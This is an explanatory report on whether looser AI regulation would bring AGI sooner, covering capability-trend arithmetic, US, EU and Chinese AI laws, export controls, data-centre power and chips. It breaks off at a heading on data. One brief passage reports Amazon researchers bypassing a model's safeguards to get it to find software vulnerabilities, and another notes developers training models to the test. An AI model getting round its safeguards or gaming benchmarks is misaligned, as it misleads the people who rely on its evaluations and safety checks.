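# Would looser AI regulation bring artificial general intelligence closer, and what does the answer depend on?

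## What the question asks and how a change of pace becomes a change of date

Several companies are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system about as capable as people across most cognitive work. They work under rules on electricity, chips, data, testing and liability, and governments have recently loosened some of these rules and added others. Deregulation here means repealing, weakening, delaying, overriding or no longer enforcing any rule that affects AI developers. The question is whether deregulation would make AGI arrive sooner, and by how much.

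Looser rules could bring AGI closer. How much closer depends on which rules are loosened, whether those rules were slowing developers down, and how capable a system must be to count as AGI. If loosening them speeds up development, the same percentage increase in pace brings AGI forward by more time the further away it is. For example, a 10% faster pace brings AGI forward by about a month if it is one year away, and by about eleven months if it is ten years away.

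### The basic terms

The working definition above is one of many. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) use a similar one in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from the American policy research institute RAND: systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level across a wide range of domains. Language models drafted most of the review's text and researchers checked it. It lists eight definitions in use, which range from matching a well-educated adult on psychological tests to changing society as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

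A timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach AGI or some other stated level. Most timelines give only a date or a probability, which is of limited use to anyone deciding about a law. Sarma and colleagues point out that an official who knows an event has a 20% chance of happening still knows little about whether a particular decision would change that chance. They recommend conditional forecasts, which state how the date would change if something else happened first. The question about deregulation calls for a forecast of this type. It is harder to answer than an ordinary forecasting question because it compares two futures, only one of which can be observed.

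The companies that matter most for the date of AGI are the frontier developers, which train models at or near the highest capability yet reached. There are few of them, and three (OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic) set every record for general capability between September 2024 and June 2026, according to data from Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures trends in AI. A rule that never applies to frontier developers can affect the date of AGI only indirectly.

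During training, a computer repeatedly adjusts the numbers inside a model until the model does well on its training data. Training compute is the total amount of calculation this takes, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. Developers can make a better model by using more compute. They can also find methods that reach the same result with less calculation, which is called algorithmic progress. Effective compute combines the two by multiplying training compute by the gain from better algorithms.

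Suppose developers use four times as much training compute each year, and better methods each year cut the compute needed for a given result to a third. Effective compute then grows twelvefold a year. Suppose also that each multiplication of effective compute by the same factor raises capability by the same amount, which is a common simplification. For capability to rise 10% faster, effective compute has to grow about 15-fold a year. If methods improve no faster than before, training compute must then grow about 5.1-fold every year instead of fourfold. Deregulation that gives developers a one-time 25% increase in chips, without changing the growth rate afterwards, has a much smaller effect, bringing AGI forward by about one month however far away it is.

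Whether a rule affects the pace depends on the binding constraint, the limit that sets the pace at a given moment. A developer with land and power but no chips gains nothing from quicker building permits. Once the chips arrive, it may have to wait for permits instead. Sarma and colleagues name five conditions that could bring on a long stagnation in AI: a technical plateau, compute bottlenecks, tighter credit, public backlash and regulatory intervention. Removing regulation helps little while one of the other four is limiting progress.

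Some evidence suggests that the physical inputs will not run out soon. For a report that Google DeepMind commissioned, Epoch AI extrapolated the growth of compute, power and training data to 2030, looked for bottlenecks, and judged that each could likely be overcome. That conclusion is uncertain, and Google DeepMind has an interest in it. But if it is roughly right, rules on these inputs probably delay access to them or raise their price, and seldom cut them off.

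### Progress, national lead and adoption

People who say that deregulation would "speed up AI" may mean that AI progress itself would go faster, that one country would pull ahead of the others, or that AI products would reach users sooner. A rule can change one of these without changing the others.

The date of AGI is the day the first system anywhere meets the definition of AGI, no matter who built it or whether anyone else can use it. That date therefore depends on progress at the frontier.

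One country's lead over another can grow without the frontier moving any faster. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which scored 157 on Epoch AI's capability index. The trend line through the record-setting models had passed that level in February, so Kimi K3 was about five months behind. The hardware gap is wider. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. If an American rule slowed Chinese developers, the five months might become ten, but AGI would still arrive on the same day as long as American companies were going to build it first. Conversely, a change that speeds up every developer equally brings AGI closer without giving any country a larger share of the frontier.

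Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, when it is deployed in widely used products, and when it measurably affects the economy or security. The delays between these stages vary widely. Productivity in American manufacturing rose two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity, while ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its launch. So a computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right. Rules on the use of AI in hospitals, banks or hiring mainly affect adoption, so loosening them could put more AI into workplaces without improving the best model.

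Adoption and progress are not fully separate, because adoption brings in revenue and revenue pays for compute. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in 2023. A rule that keeps paying customers away could therefore slow frontier progress too, after a delay, if investors did not make up the lost revenue. But faster adoption alone does not establish this effect on progress, which has to be argued separately.

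### Distance divided by speed

For progress at the frontier, one relation connects a change of rules to a change of date:

$$\text{time to AGI} = \frac{\text{remaining distance}}{\text{speed}}$$

Deregulation affects how fast AI advances toward AGI, and the definition of AGI determines how much further it has to go. Calculating the change in arrival date requires a common unit for both, such as points on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

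The index combines results from many benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI models. A single benchmark is a poor ruler because models soon score close to 100% on it, and after that it cannot tell a good model from a better one. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes the remedy, a statistical method from educational testing that makes it possible to compare students who sat different exams. It gives each model a capability $C$, and each benchmark a difficulty $D$ and a slope $\alpha$, and chooses all of these together so that they fit the observed scores:

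$$\text{expected score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha (C - D)}}$$

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, and the benchmark's slope determines how fast the score rises as capability grows. ARC-AGI and WeirdML have the same difficulty, but to go from 20% to 80%, a model needs to gain about 13 index points on ARC-AGI and about 35 on WeirdML. At 15 points a year, that takes about ten months on ARC-AGI and over two years on WeirdML. The underlying rate of progress is the same in both cases, which is a good reason not to judge the pace of AI from any one benchmark.

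The scale's zero and unit are arbitrary, so only differences between scores are meaningful. Epoch AI set the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) a score of 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) a score of 150. Epoch AI found that the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. It linked the change roughly to the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. Its later fit gives 14 points a year since September 2024.

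Suppose the bar for AGI lies 45 points above today's best model, a little more than twice the distance from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5. At 15 points a year, AGI is 3 years away. If deregulation makes progress 10% faster, or 16.5 points a year, the same 45 points take 2.73 years, and AGI arrives about 3.3 months sooner. If instead the pace stays at 15 points a year but someone sets the bar 15 points higher, AGI arrives a year later. In this example, a moderate disagreement about what counts as AGI moves the date more than three times as much as deregulation does.

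In general, a pace faster by a fraction $g$ saves $g/(1+g)$ of the waiting time, which for 10% is one eleventh. The saving applies only to the time left when the faster pace begins, so if the repeal takes a year to have any effect, the 3.3 months shrink to 2.2. A slowdown changes the date slightly more than a speedup of the same percentage does. For example, a pace 10% slower delays AGI by 4 months.

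A 10% regulatory effect would be small beside the acceleration of 2024. At the old pace of 8 points a year, the 45 points would take 5.6 years, and the move to 15 points a year cut that by more than two and a half years. A 10% effect would also be very hard to detect. After a year it would have added 1.5 points to the best score, while Epoch AI's 90% interval around the score of Claude Fable 5, a record holder in June 2026, is more than 6 points wide. The capability trend therefore cannot support a claim that a recent law has sped up or slowed down progress.

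The speed is not constant either. Bogaart and colleagues report that Claude Fable 5.2 set a new record of 174 in November 2026, compared with about 168 expected from the earlier trend. They say AI systems' contributions to AI research could be accelerating progress, but caution that the score is "just one data point". If the pace is rising, AGI is closer than the simple division suggests, and a given percentage gain from deregulation saves less time because less time remains.

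The estimate of distance has less support than the estimate of speed. No score on the index marks AGI, so the 45 points only illustrate the arithmetic. Equal gains on the index also don't mean equal gains on other measures. Epoch AI notes that, when it launched the index, a 5-point gain corresponded to roughly a doubling in the length of tasks AI systems could complete. If that still held, 45 points would mean nine doublings, or tasks about 500 times as long.

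The date also depends on which skills the bar tests. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee gives the model scores of 166 overall, 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering. At 15 points a year, the six-point gap between mathematics and software engineering equals nearly five months of progress.

Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, tested AI models on ordinary office work. They gave the models tasks that Epoch's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and graded the results by the standards they apply to people. The leading models averaged 65%. They give several reasons why models score higher on benchmarks than on this kind of work: benchmarks often compare new models with older ones rather than with people, they favour tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train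 models to the test. When Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, repeated the exercise in November with six models, none met the standard for an employee, including the two at the top of the index. In the same month, the business-school professor Ethan Mollick called Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, according to thezvi in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. The remaining distance may be a few points by Mollick's standard, but it is larger by Epoch's standard for employees, and nobody knows by how much.

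## Which rules bind AI developers and which have been loosened

Deregulation can speed up AI development only if some rule was slowing it down, and fewer rules do that than one would expect from the public debate. Most AI laws deal with what a developer publishes about a model or what customers do with it, and hardly any apply to its training.

Rules can affect a developer at five steps: acquiring chips, power and data; training a model; testing it and reporting the results; releasing it; and having customers use it. A delay at one step does not always delay the next. A developer that has to wait a month to release one model can use that month to train its successor, but it loses the month if it has to wait before training. Rules on chips, power and data mostly come from older fields of law, such as building permits, export controls and copyright, while laws written specifically for AI mostly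 concern the other four steps.

### Training

The United States, the European Union and China all let a company train a large general-purpose model without a licence. The EU's AI Act exempts research and development done before a model goes on the market. China's 2023 measures on generative AI exempt organisations that do not offer their service to the public in mainland China.

California came close to regulating training itself. In 2024 its legislature passed SB 1047, which covered models that took more than $10^{26}$ FLOP and over $100 million to train. The bill would have required developers, before training such a model, to write a safety protocol and create a way to shut the model down completely. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

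Of the American rules that took effect, President Biden's executive order of October 2023 applied most directly to training. It required companies to tell the federal government about any model they were training, or planned to train, with more than $10^{26}$ FLOP, and to share the results of their safety tests. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, the strongest model at the time, was trained with about a fifth of that amount. The order also covered any computing cluster capable of $10^{20}$ operations a second, which could reach the training threshold in about 12 days at full theoretical speed. But it gave no official the power to refuse permission to train, so a company that had filed its report could continue.

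President Trump revoked the order on his first day in office, in January 2025, but a rule the Commerce Department had proposed under it in September 2024 remained pending. The rule would have required the reports every quarter. AI investors and companies such as OpenAI objected to it, according to The New Republic's *Trump Quietly Killed AI Safeguard After Accepting Millions*, which relays an investigation by The Lever. The administration formally withdrew the proposal in December 2025. Since the rule never took effect, its withdrawal cannot have sped up any training run. At most, it spared a few large companies future reporting work.

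AI executives and investors gave millions of dollars to Trump's political organisation, which The New Republic mentions alongside the repeal. These donations are weak evidence that the reporting rule would have slowed anyone down, because the donors wanted many things from the administration and may have feared what the rule would lead to more than the rule itself.

The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended that federal agencies identify other rules that hinder AI and revise or repeal them. It also recommended that agencies consider a state's AI laws when awarding discretionary funds. The plan did not itself repeal any rules.

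### Testing and reporting

With the federal duty gone, states wrote their own. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that train a model with more than $10^{26}$ FLOP, the same threshold as in Biden's executive order. Its heavier duties apply to those with over $500 million in annual revenue. The law doesn't require the state to approve models, but a large developer has to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. It must also publish a report when it deploys a new frontier model, and notify the state of a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger.

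The maximum fine under SB 53 is $1 million per violation, about what Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure every 13 minutes in the third quarter of 2026. Companies have other reasons to obey the law, such as reputation, but duties this small seem unlikely to change the schedule of a training run.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, imposes similar duties, with a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. The bill the legislature passed in 2025 would also have barred developers from deploying a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that dropped this ban and brought the law close to California's. Illinois also has a frontier safety law, SB 315. California's AB 2013 requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, and its SB 942 covers watermarks on AI-generated content.

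The EU requires more. Since August 2025, any company that puts a new general-purpose model on the European market has had to document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. The AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than $10^{25}$ FLOP, a tenth of the American threshold, carries systemic risk. Its developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will, evaluate the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. Under the Commission's guidelines, a model's lifecycle begins with its large pre-training run, so a developer that plans to sell in Europe has to consider these risks during training, but it can continue training without waiting for the Commission to respond.

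At the federal level in the United States, developers have so far made promises. On September 29, 2026, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the text quoted in IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord*, each company promises to monitor its models during training and deployment, have an internal team check that the controls work, bring in an outside auditor, and put a board committee in charge of the process. The signatories also agreed that writing these steps into law might make sense "over time".

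The accord is the only one of these American arrangements that explicitly covers monitoring during training, and it has no legal force. It sets up no common auditor and no single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. A company could therefore choose an auditor and a test that would delay it very little. On the same day, Trump signed the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), an order that replaces the term "artificial intelligence" in official usage and, by Business Standard's account, calls for a federal definition of "super intelligence" within 60 days. The order puts no duty on developers. In October he set up a Super Intelligence Force of senior officials, which must report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The report is therefore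 due by early February 2027.

### Release

The American government has kept a finished frontier model from its users, and it did so without an AI law.

The US government's official policy on model releases is mild. In May 2026 the White House called off the signing of an order on AI and cybersecurity about three hours before the ceremony. Lawfare reported that Trump "didn't like certain aspects of it". He signed a version on June 2. Under that order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency decides which models have cyber capabilities strong enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners. Under Section 3(c), none of these provisions authorizes mandatory licensing of the development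 or release of models.

Ten days later the government restricted two models anyway. On June 9 Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small number of cybersecurity partners. Anthropic reports in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that on June 12 it received an export control directive barring all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from both models, including its own foreign employees. It switched both models off for every customer, explaining in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time.

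The suspension therefore resulted from a government order, although the order stopped short of a full shutdown. Anthropic extended the restriction to Americans because it saw no other way to comply. A US official also confirmed the directive, according to National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, which calls it the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model. Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's June 30 letter telling the company that a licence was "no longer required". The letter came eighteen days after the directive, and Fable 5 returned on July 1.

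It is less clear whether the directive was justified. The directive followed a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic says weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could produce the one demonstration of an attack. Anthropic is an interested party, and by its account the government's June 12 letter gave no details of the security concern.

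In return for the lifting of export controls, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, help develop standards for future models and report malicious activity, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that Lutnick could reimpose the controls if the company broke its commitments or circumstances changed.

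The part of the directive about employees matters more for the pace of progress than the lost sales. American export law treats giving a foreigner access to controlled technology as an export, even inside the United States. If such a directive lasted a year, it would keep some of the researchers who build the next model from using the current one. Eighteen days were probably too few to do much harm, though nobody can tell whether Fable 5.2, the record-setting model of November, would otherwise have come a few weeks sooner.

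The same month, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request. The Next Web's *Silicon Valley backed Trump to kill AI regulation* (2026) puts the number of partners at roughly 20. It also cites a Politico report in which executives at frontier companies complained that the administration's case-by-case oversight did more damage than anything Biden had proposed. One called it "a de facto European-style licensing regime". Saif Khan, who advised the Commerce Department under Biden, described an "almost complete moratorium on new releases".

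The comparison with Biden is accurate for releases. His administration asked for reports, and its export rules never tried to block a release inside the United States. But the executives spoke anonymously and were seeking better terms, Khan has his own record to defend, and the near-moratorium he described began to lift within days. Dean Ball, who wrote the Action Plan and was about to join OpenAI, thought the government's concerns were entirely legitimate but its reaction was probably excessive. None of them claimed that the government had stopped anyone from training.

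The complaint also weakens a simple case for deregulation, because the executives were asking for rules. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* (2026) describes a system of company-specific interventions with few published standards, where companies must deal with personalities and politics as much as policy. In May, Fortune (2026) was already describing an ad hoc licensing process for an earlier Mythos model. Repealing every AI law in the country would not have affected the June directive, because the government used export powers it already had. A statute with deadlines and clear criteria might give developers more freedom in practice than they have now. Fortune (2026) reported that by August 4 the administration had finished its voluntary framework for cybersecurity tests and was meeting AI companies about it. The framework gives developers a procedure to follow but does not limit the government's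 power to issue another directive.

Since August 2026, the European Commission has had explicit legal power to demand information about a general-purpose AI model, evaluate it, restrict or withdraw it from the European market, and fine its developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. An American developer that lost access to Europe would lose revenue but could keep training at home. In China, a company that offers a generative AI service capable of influencing public opinion must pass a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. This can delay a public launch, but the company can work on its next model in the meantime.

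### Use

The EU has also given the clearest recent example of loosening, in its rules on how AI is used. The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, which cover AI in areas such as hiring, credit and education, were due to apply from August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, delayed them until December 2027. For AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, it moved the date from August 2027 to August 2028. The delay helps the banks and hospitals that buy AI systems and the firms that sell to them. The Omnibus did not postpone the duties for general-purpose models, so frontier developers gain mainly through extra sales.

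American states regulate use too. Connecticut passed a bill in May 2026 with safeguards for AI in employment, consumer systems and platforms for young people, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026). Technology companies object to the growing patchwork of such laws, which can make products more expensive to sell in all fifty states. But a developer trains a model once, however many states it sells in.

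### Whether any law has slowed frontier training

People on both sides of the debate sometimes claim that almost no law has slowed the training of a frontier model. That claim fits the main rules written or used against AI developers fairly well.

| Rule | Whom it covers | In effect | Can it stop or delay a training run? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biden's executive order | Developers above $10^{26}$ FLOP, owners of large clusters | October 2023 to January 2025 | No, reports only |
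| Commerce reporting rule | Similar developers and cluster owners | Never | No, reports only |
| California's SB 53 | Developers above $10^{26}$ FLOP | Since January 2026 | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | From January 2027 | No |
| EU duties on general-purpose models | Developers that sell in the EU | Since August 2025, with Commission enforcement since August 2026 | No, but the Commission can withdraw a model from the market |
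| China's generative AI measures | Public services in mainland China | Since August 2023 | No, but they can delay a launch |
| June 2026 cybersecurity order | Developers that volunteer | Since June 2026 | No |
| Directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Anthropic | June 12 to 30, 2026 | Only indirectly, through foreign staff |
| White House accord | Six signatories | Since September 2026 | No, it is voluntary |

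The exceptions are mostly rules on inputs, such as chips and data. American export controls have limited the chips that Chinese developers can buy for training. Data protection law has also delayed a particular use of data in Europe. In June 2024 Meta paused its plan to train models on European users' public posts after Ireland's data protection regulator asked it to, and it did not resume until 2025. Meta's frontier work continued, however, and the month after the pause it released Llama 3.1, its largest model up to then.

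A law can also slow training without giving regulators the power to stop it. Safety staff may have to write reports when they could be doing research, and managers may put off an experiment that they would have to explain to a regulator. Companies seldom publish anything that would reveal such decisions, so the lack of known cases is weaker evidence against these delays than it seems. It still makes a large hidden effect less likely, because developers that lobby against regulation would want to publicise a training run that a law had delayed.

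Laws on chips and data restrict AI training more than the laws that regulate training directly. An American government that repealed AI statutes to bring AGI closer would remove few limits on training runs.

### Preemption and the rules still to come

Advocates of deregulation have a better argument about future laws than about current ones. If states and Congress are about to pass stricter laws, blocking them could prevent a slowdown in AI development, even if repealing current laws would not speed it up. Much of the fight in Washington has been over preemption, in which a federal act overrides state laws on the same matter.

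The Senate rejected broad federal preemption of state AI laws in 2025 by 99 votes to 1. That December, Trump tried to achieve part of it without Congress. *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026) reports that he ordered federal agencies to identify and challenge "onerous" state AI laws and to consider withholding funds from states that had them. The funds included grants from a $42.5 billion broadband programme. Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, replied that an executive order cannot block states. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that the effort had stalled in the courts by June 2026.

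That article describes the most serious attempt in Congress, a draft by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. For three years, it would have barred states from regulating how companies build AI models, but not how people use them. In exchange, developers that have trained the most powerful models and have more than $500 million in revenue would have had to hire licensed auditors every six months and give them full access to records, staff and systems. Penalties could have reached $1 million per violation per day. At that rate, one violation lasting a full quarter would have cost about $92 million, or roughly 1% of Anthropic's recent quarterly spending on compute and infrastructure.

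Preemption of this kind is only partly deregulation. SB 53 does not require audits, so a large developer in California would have exchanged a lighter state law for a heavier federal one. A March 2026 draft by Senator Marsha Blackburn would have left more state laws in force, because it overrode them only where they conflicted with the federal act, according to Mondaq's *Congress Takes Aim At AI*.

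Obernolte and Trahan then split their draft into separate bills. Eleven cleared the House Science Committee in July, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, and Obernolte hoped to combine them for a vote in December, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). The safety rules went into the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte introduced on July 23. It imposes duties that grow with the developer's size and include risk plans, incident reports and independent audits, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes independent verification and supports the bill, wanted the government to be able to press companies to close safety gaps early, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent".

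The November 3 midterm elections changed the outlook, with Democrats winning at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Trahan was reworking the FRONTIER Act and might go ahead without Obernolte. Her new version would override only state laws that are less strict than the federal one. It would also require disclosure and audits of recursive self-improvement, the use of AI systems to build new models with little human involvement. Because this requirement would apply to research inside the company, well before any release, it could affect the pace of development in a way that present laws do not.

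Congress had passed none of this by December 1, 2026. The new majorities take their seats in January but are too small to act alone. Ending a Senate filibuster takes 60 votes, four more than the Democrats have, and overriding a presidential veto takes two thirds of both chambers. Lau and colleagues think the states may move faster, because Democrats took full control of six more state governments in the same election.

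## How rules on electricity, chips, data and migration affect the pace

Laws that do not mention AI can still delay AI developers. A data centre needs building and environmental permits and a connection to the grid. Export law covers its chips, copyright law covers much of the text that developers train on, and many of their researchers need visas. The best argument that deregulation would bring AGI closer is based on these general laws.

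The abundance movement argues that layers of well-meant procedure have made it slow and expensive to build things people need, such as homes and railways. In *From Paralysis to Progress*, Frazier, a fellow in AI law at the University of Texas, applies this argument to AI. He observes that homeowners dominate zoning hearings because the people who would move into new homes are not there to speak, and that a builder who faces an unpredictable approval process may go elsewhere or give up. He mainly criticises state AI laws, which he expects to slow AI development "to a crawl", but he names no model that such a law has delayed. His evidence comes from construction, where environmental impact statements take three years on average for some projects, so his argument is stronger for data centres than for AI models.

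Delays matter a lot in a field that grows this fast. If training compute grows fivefold a year, a developer whose new sites all open a year late has to train with a fifth of the compute it had planned.

### Electricity and sites

Anthropic's *Build AI in America* (2025) forecast that a single frontier training run would need a 2-gigawatt (GW) data centre in 2027 and a 5 GW one in 2028, and that American AI as a whole would need at least 50 GW by 2028. Five gigawatts is more than 5% of the record peak demand on the main Texas grid.

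Developers need most approvals before construction starts. Anthropic expected a gigawatt-scale data centre to take up to two years to build, so a site meant to run in 2028 needed its approvals by 2026. Federal, state and local authorities can each require permits for land use and environmental effects, and some of these take years. New transmission lines have taken more than ten years on average since 2005. Anthropic says construction permits in China typically take three to six months.

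Anthropic would profit from quicker permits, but others describe the same waits. Before a grid operator connects a new power plant, it simulates how the plant would change the flow of power at peak demand and works out which lines need upgrading. The applicant then learns how much it would have to pay and decides whether to continue. Works in Progress' *What's really slowing down the AI buildout* explains why this process is slow. American grids take applications in order of arrival and charge little for a place in the queue, so developers file speculative requests, sometimes for the same project in several places. Applicants have withdrawn 72% of the requests made since 2000, and each withdrawal can force the operator to redo its studies of later projects. The median power plant waited less than 20 months for a connection in 2005 and 55 months in 2023. Foley & Lardner, a law firm, cites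 2026 data from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory that put the median above five years for projects that get built. Data centres wait in a separate queue with similar problems, so the five-year figure does not apply to them directly.

Better rules could shorten these waits without new power lines, because much of the grid's capacity goes unused outside a few peak hours. Texas lets a power plant connect before grid upgrades are finished if it agrees to shut down when the lines are full. A data centre could likewise connect early if it agreed to use less power at peak times. In June 2026 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission ordered six regional grid operators to justify or reform their rules for large customers with flexible demand, according to the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank. Abolishing the queue would not work, because connecting everyone at once would overload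 the lines.

The federal government has already loosened the rules it controls. In May 2025 the Supreme Court told judges to defer more to agencies in disputes over environmental reviews. In July Trump ordered agencies to speed up permits for data centres that need more than 100 megawatts, look for ways to exempt them from full environmental review, and offer them federal land. But federal environmental review generally applies only to projects that need federal permits, land or money, and many data centres on private land need none of these. States and towns control zoning, which Anthropic lists among the most common causes of failed energy projects.

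State and local rules on data centres are getting stricter. IFP reports that opponents blocked or delayed dozens of projects in the first quarter of 2026, that fourteen states are considering moratoria, and that New York has paused permits for the largest new sites. A president who wants to speed up construction can do little about a town council that rejects a data centre, except move the project to federal land.

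Even Texas, where developers go to build quickly, has paused approvals for data centres. On August 3, 2026, Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data centre seeking a connection to the main state grid. The same day, the grid's operator, ERCOT, stopped its first joint study of large customers and stopped letting new data centres of 75 megawatts or more switch on. Connection requests had reached 474 gigawatts, over five times the grid's record peak demand, according to POWER's *Abbott Orders Full Audit of Texas Data Center Interconnection Queue* (2026). On September 21, Abbott also told the state's environmental agency to stop issuing permits to data centres.

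Texas's environmental agency was issuing permits again by November 16, but there was no public sign by November 28 that the grid pause had ended, according to National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads*. *Texas Large Loads* therefore calls the widespread November reports that Texas had lifted the freeze half right. ERCOT, the grid operator, must report its findings by December 10. Abbott has lost his re-election to Gina Hinojosa, who promised an immediate moratorium on data centres until legislators write stricter rules, according to Fox 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*. She takes office in January.

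The queue figure overstates how much the pause is delaying. In September ERCOT conditionally placed only 66.4 GW of the requests in its top tier and excluded 302.2 GW from the first study. The top tier is still larger than the 50 GW Anthropic thought the whole American AI sector would need by 2028, though not all of the 66.4 GW is for AI. Developers that generate all their own power may also fall outside the August order, according to National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026).

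Many developers now generate their own power on site, usually with gas. Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?*, count 75 GW of binding orders for on-site power equipment for AI. They work for SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells this data. A power plant for one gigawatt of computing costs about $5 billion, and by their estimate that gigawatt can earn $100 billion a year from AI customers, enough to pay for the plant in about 20 days. At those prices, developers will spend heavily to avoid waiting for the grid, which limits how long a slow grid can delay them. However, orders are far ahead of delivery, and only about 3 GW of American data centre capacity will run on on-site power by the end of 2026.

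On-site power plants also need approval from air-quality regulators. An air permit can take a year or more even in the fastest states, and a plant that could emit more than 250 tons of a pollutant a year needs a fuller review that can add years. Developers consider these rules when choosing locations. For its Colossus 2 data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, xAI put the power plant just across the state line in Mississippi, where the turbines could run as "temporary" units for up to 12 months without an air permit. Opponents are challenging that exemption in federal court.

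This is why Abbott's September order mattered more than it seemed to. For about eight weeks, new Texas projects officially could not get a grid connection or an air permit for their own turbines. Enforcement was incomplete, and environmental groups noticed some construction permits going through anyway, according to La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*.

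None of these obstacles has visibly stopped the largest sites from growing. The record for power capacity at a single data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. It might have doubled faster without the permit requirements, but frontier developers clearly need not wait the five years that a typical power plant spends in the queue, because they can pay for the best sites and their own turbines.

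Equipment would remain scarce even if developers needed no permits. Latitude Media puts the wait for large transformers at 80 to 120 weeks, and at three to six years for some of the biggest. Anthropic also reports a shortage of electricians. Developers can order equipment while they wait for permits, so the two delays overlap. If a permit takes three years and a transformer ordered the day the developer applies takes two, abolishing the permit saves one year, but it saves no time if the transformer takes longer than the permit.

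### Chips

Loosening export controls would probably slow the frontier slightly, because it would change who gets the chips without adding many. IFP estimates that controls on chipmaking machines have given the United States 50 to 100 times China's capacity to produce AI compute. But American developers can use only about ten times as much compute as Chinese developers (nearer seven times by Epoch AI's shares), because Chinese companies also get American chips. Washington has approved sales of Nvidia's H200, smugglers bring in other chips, and Chinese developers rent chips in third countries. The White House says Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on advanced Nvidia chips accessed through a cloud service in Thailand.

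IFP points out that while chips are in short supply, every chip sold to China is one that an American organisation cannot use. American companies have the most advanced AI, so moving chips from them to Chinese developers delays AGI unless a Chinese developer is about to overtake them. The delay would be small. If frontier developers had a one-time loss of a tenth of their chips and their compute then grew as fast as before, they would reach any given level of effective compute about two weeks later.

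Supporters of chip sales to China reply that the revenue pays for Nvidia's research and gives its suppliers a reason to build more factories, so everyone has more chips later. That could be true over a decade, but it is a weak reason to expect AGI sooner while Nvidia has more orders than it can fill and its suppliers are short of capacity.

If the United States and its allies relaxed controls on chipmaking machines, Chinese factories could produce more chips, and the world's total would rise. Chinese developers would gain most of that added compute, which would narrow the American lead long before it affected when AGI arrives.

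Memory has become another limit. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacks of memory chips placed beside the processor. Three companies (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make nearly all of it. In October 2025 SK Hynix said it had already sold its entire output for 2026, and prices of ordinary memory rose steeply that winter as manufacturers moved production to memory for AI. New factories take years to build and equip. Faster permits would speed up construction, but repealing rules could not bring new factories into production in time to meet next year's demand.

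### Data

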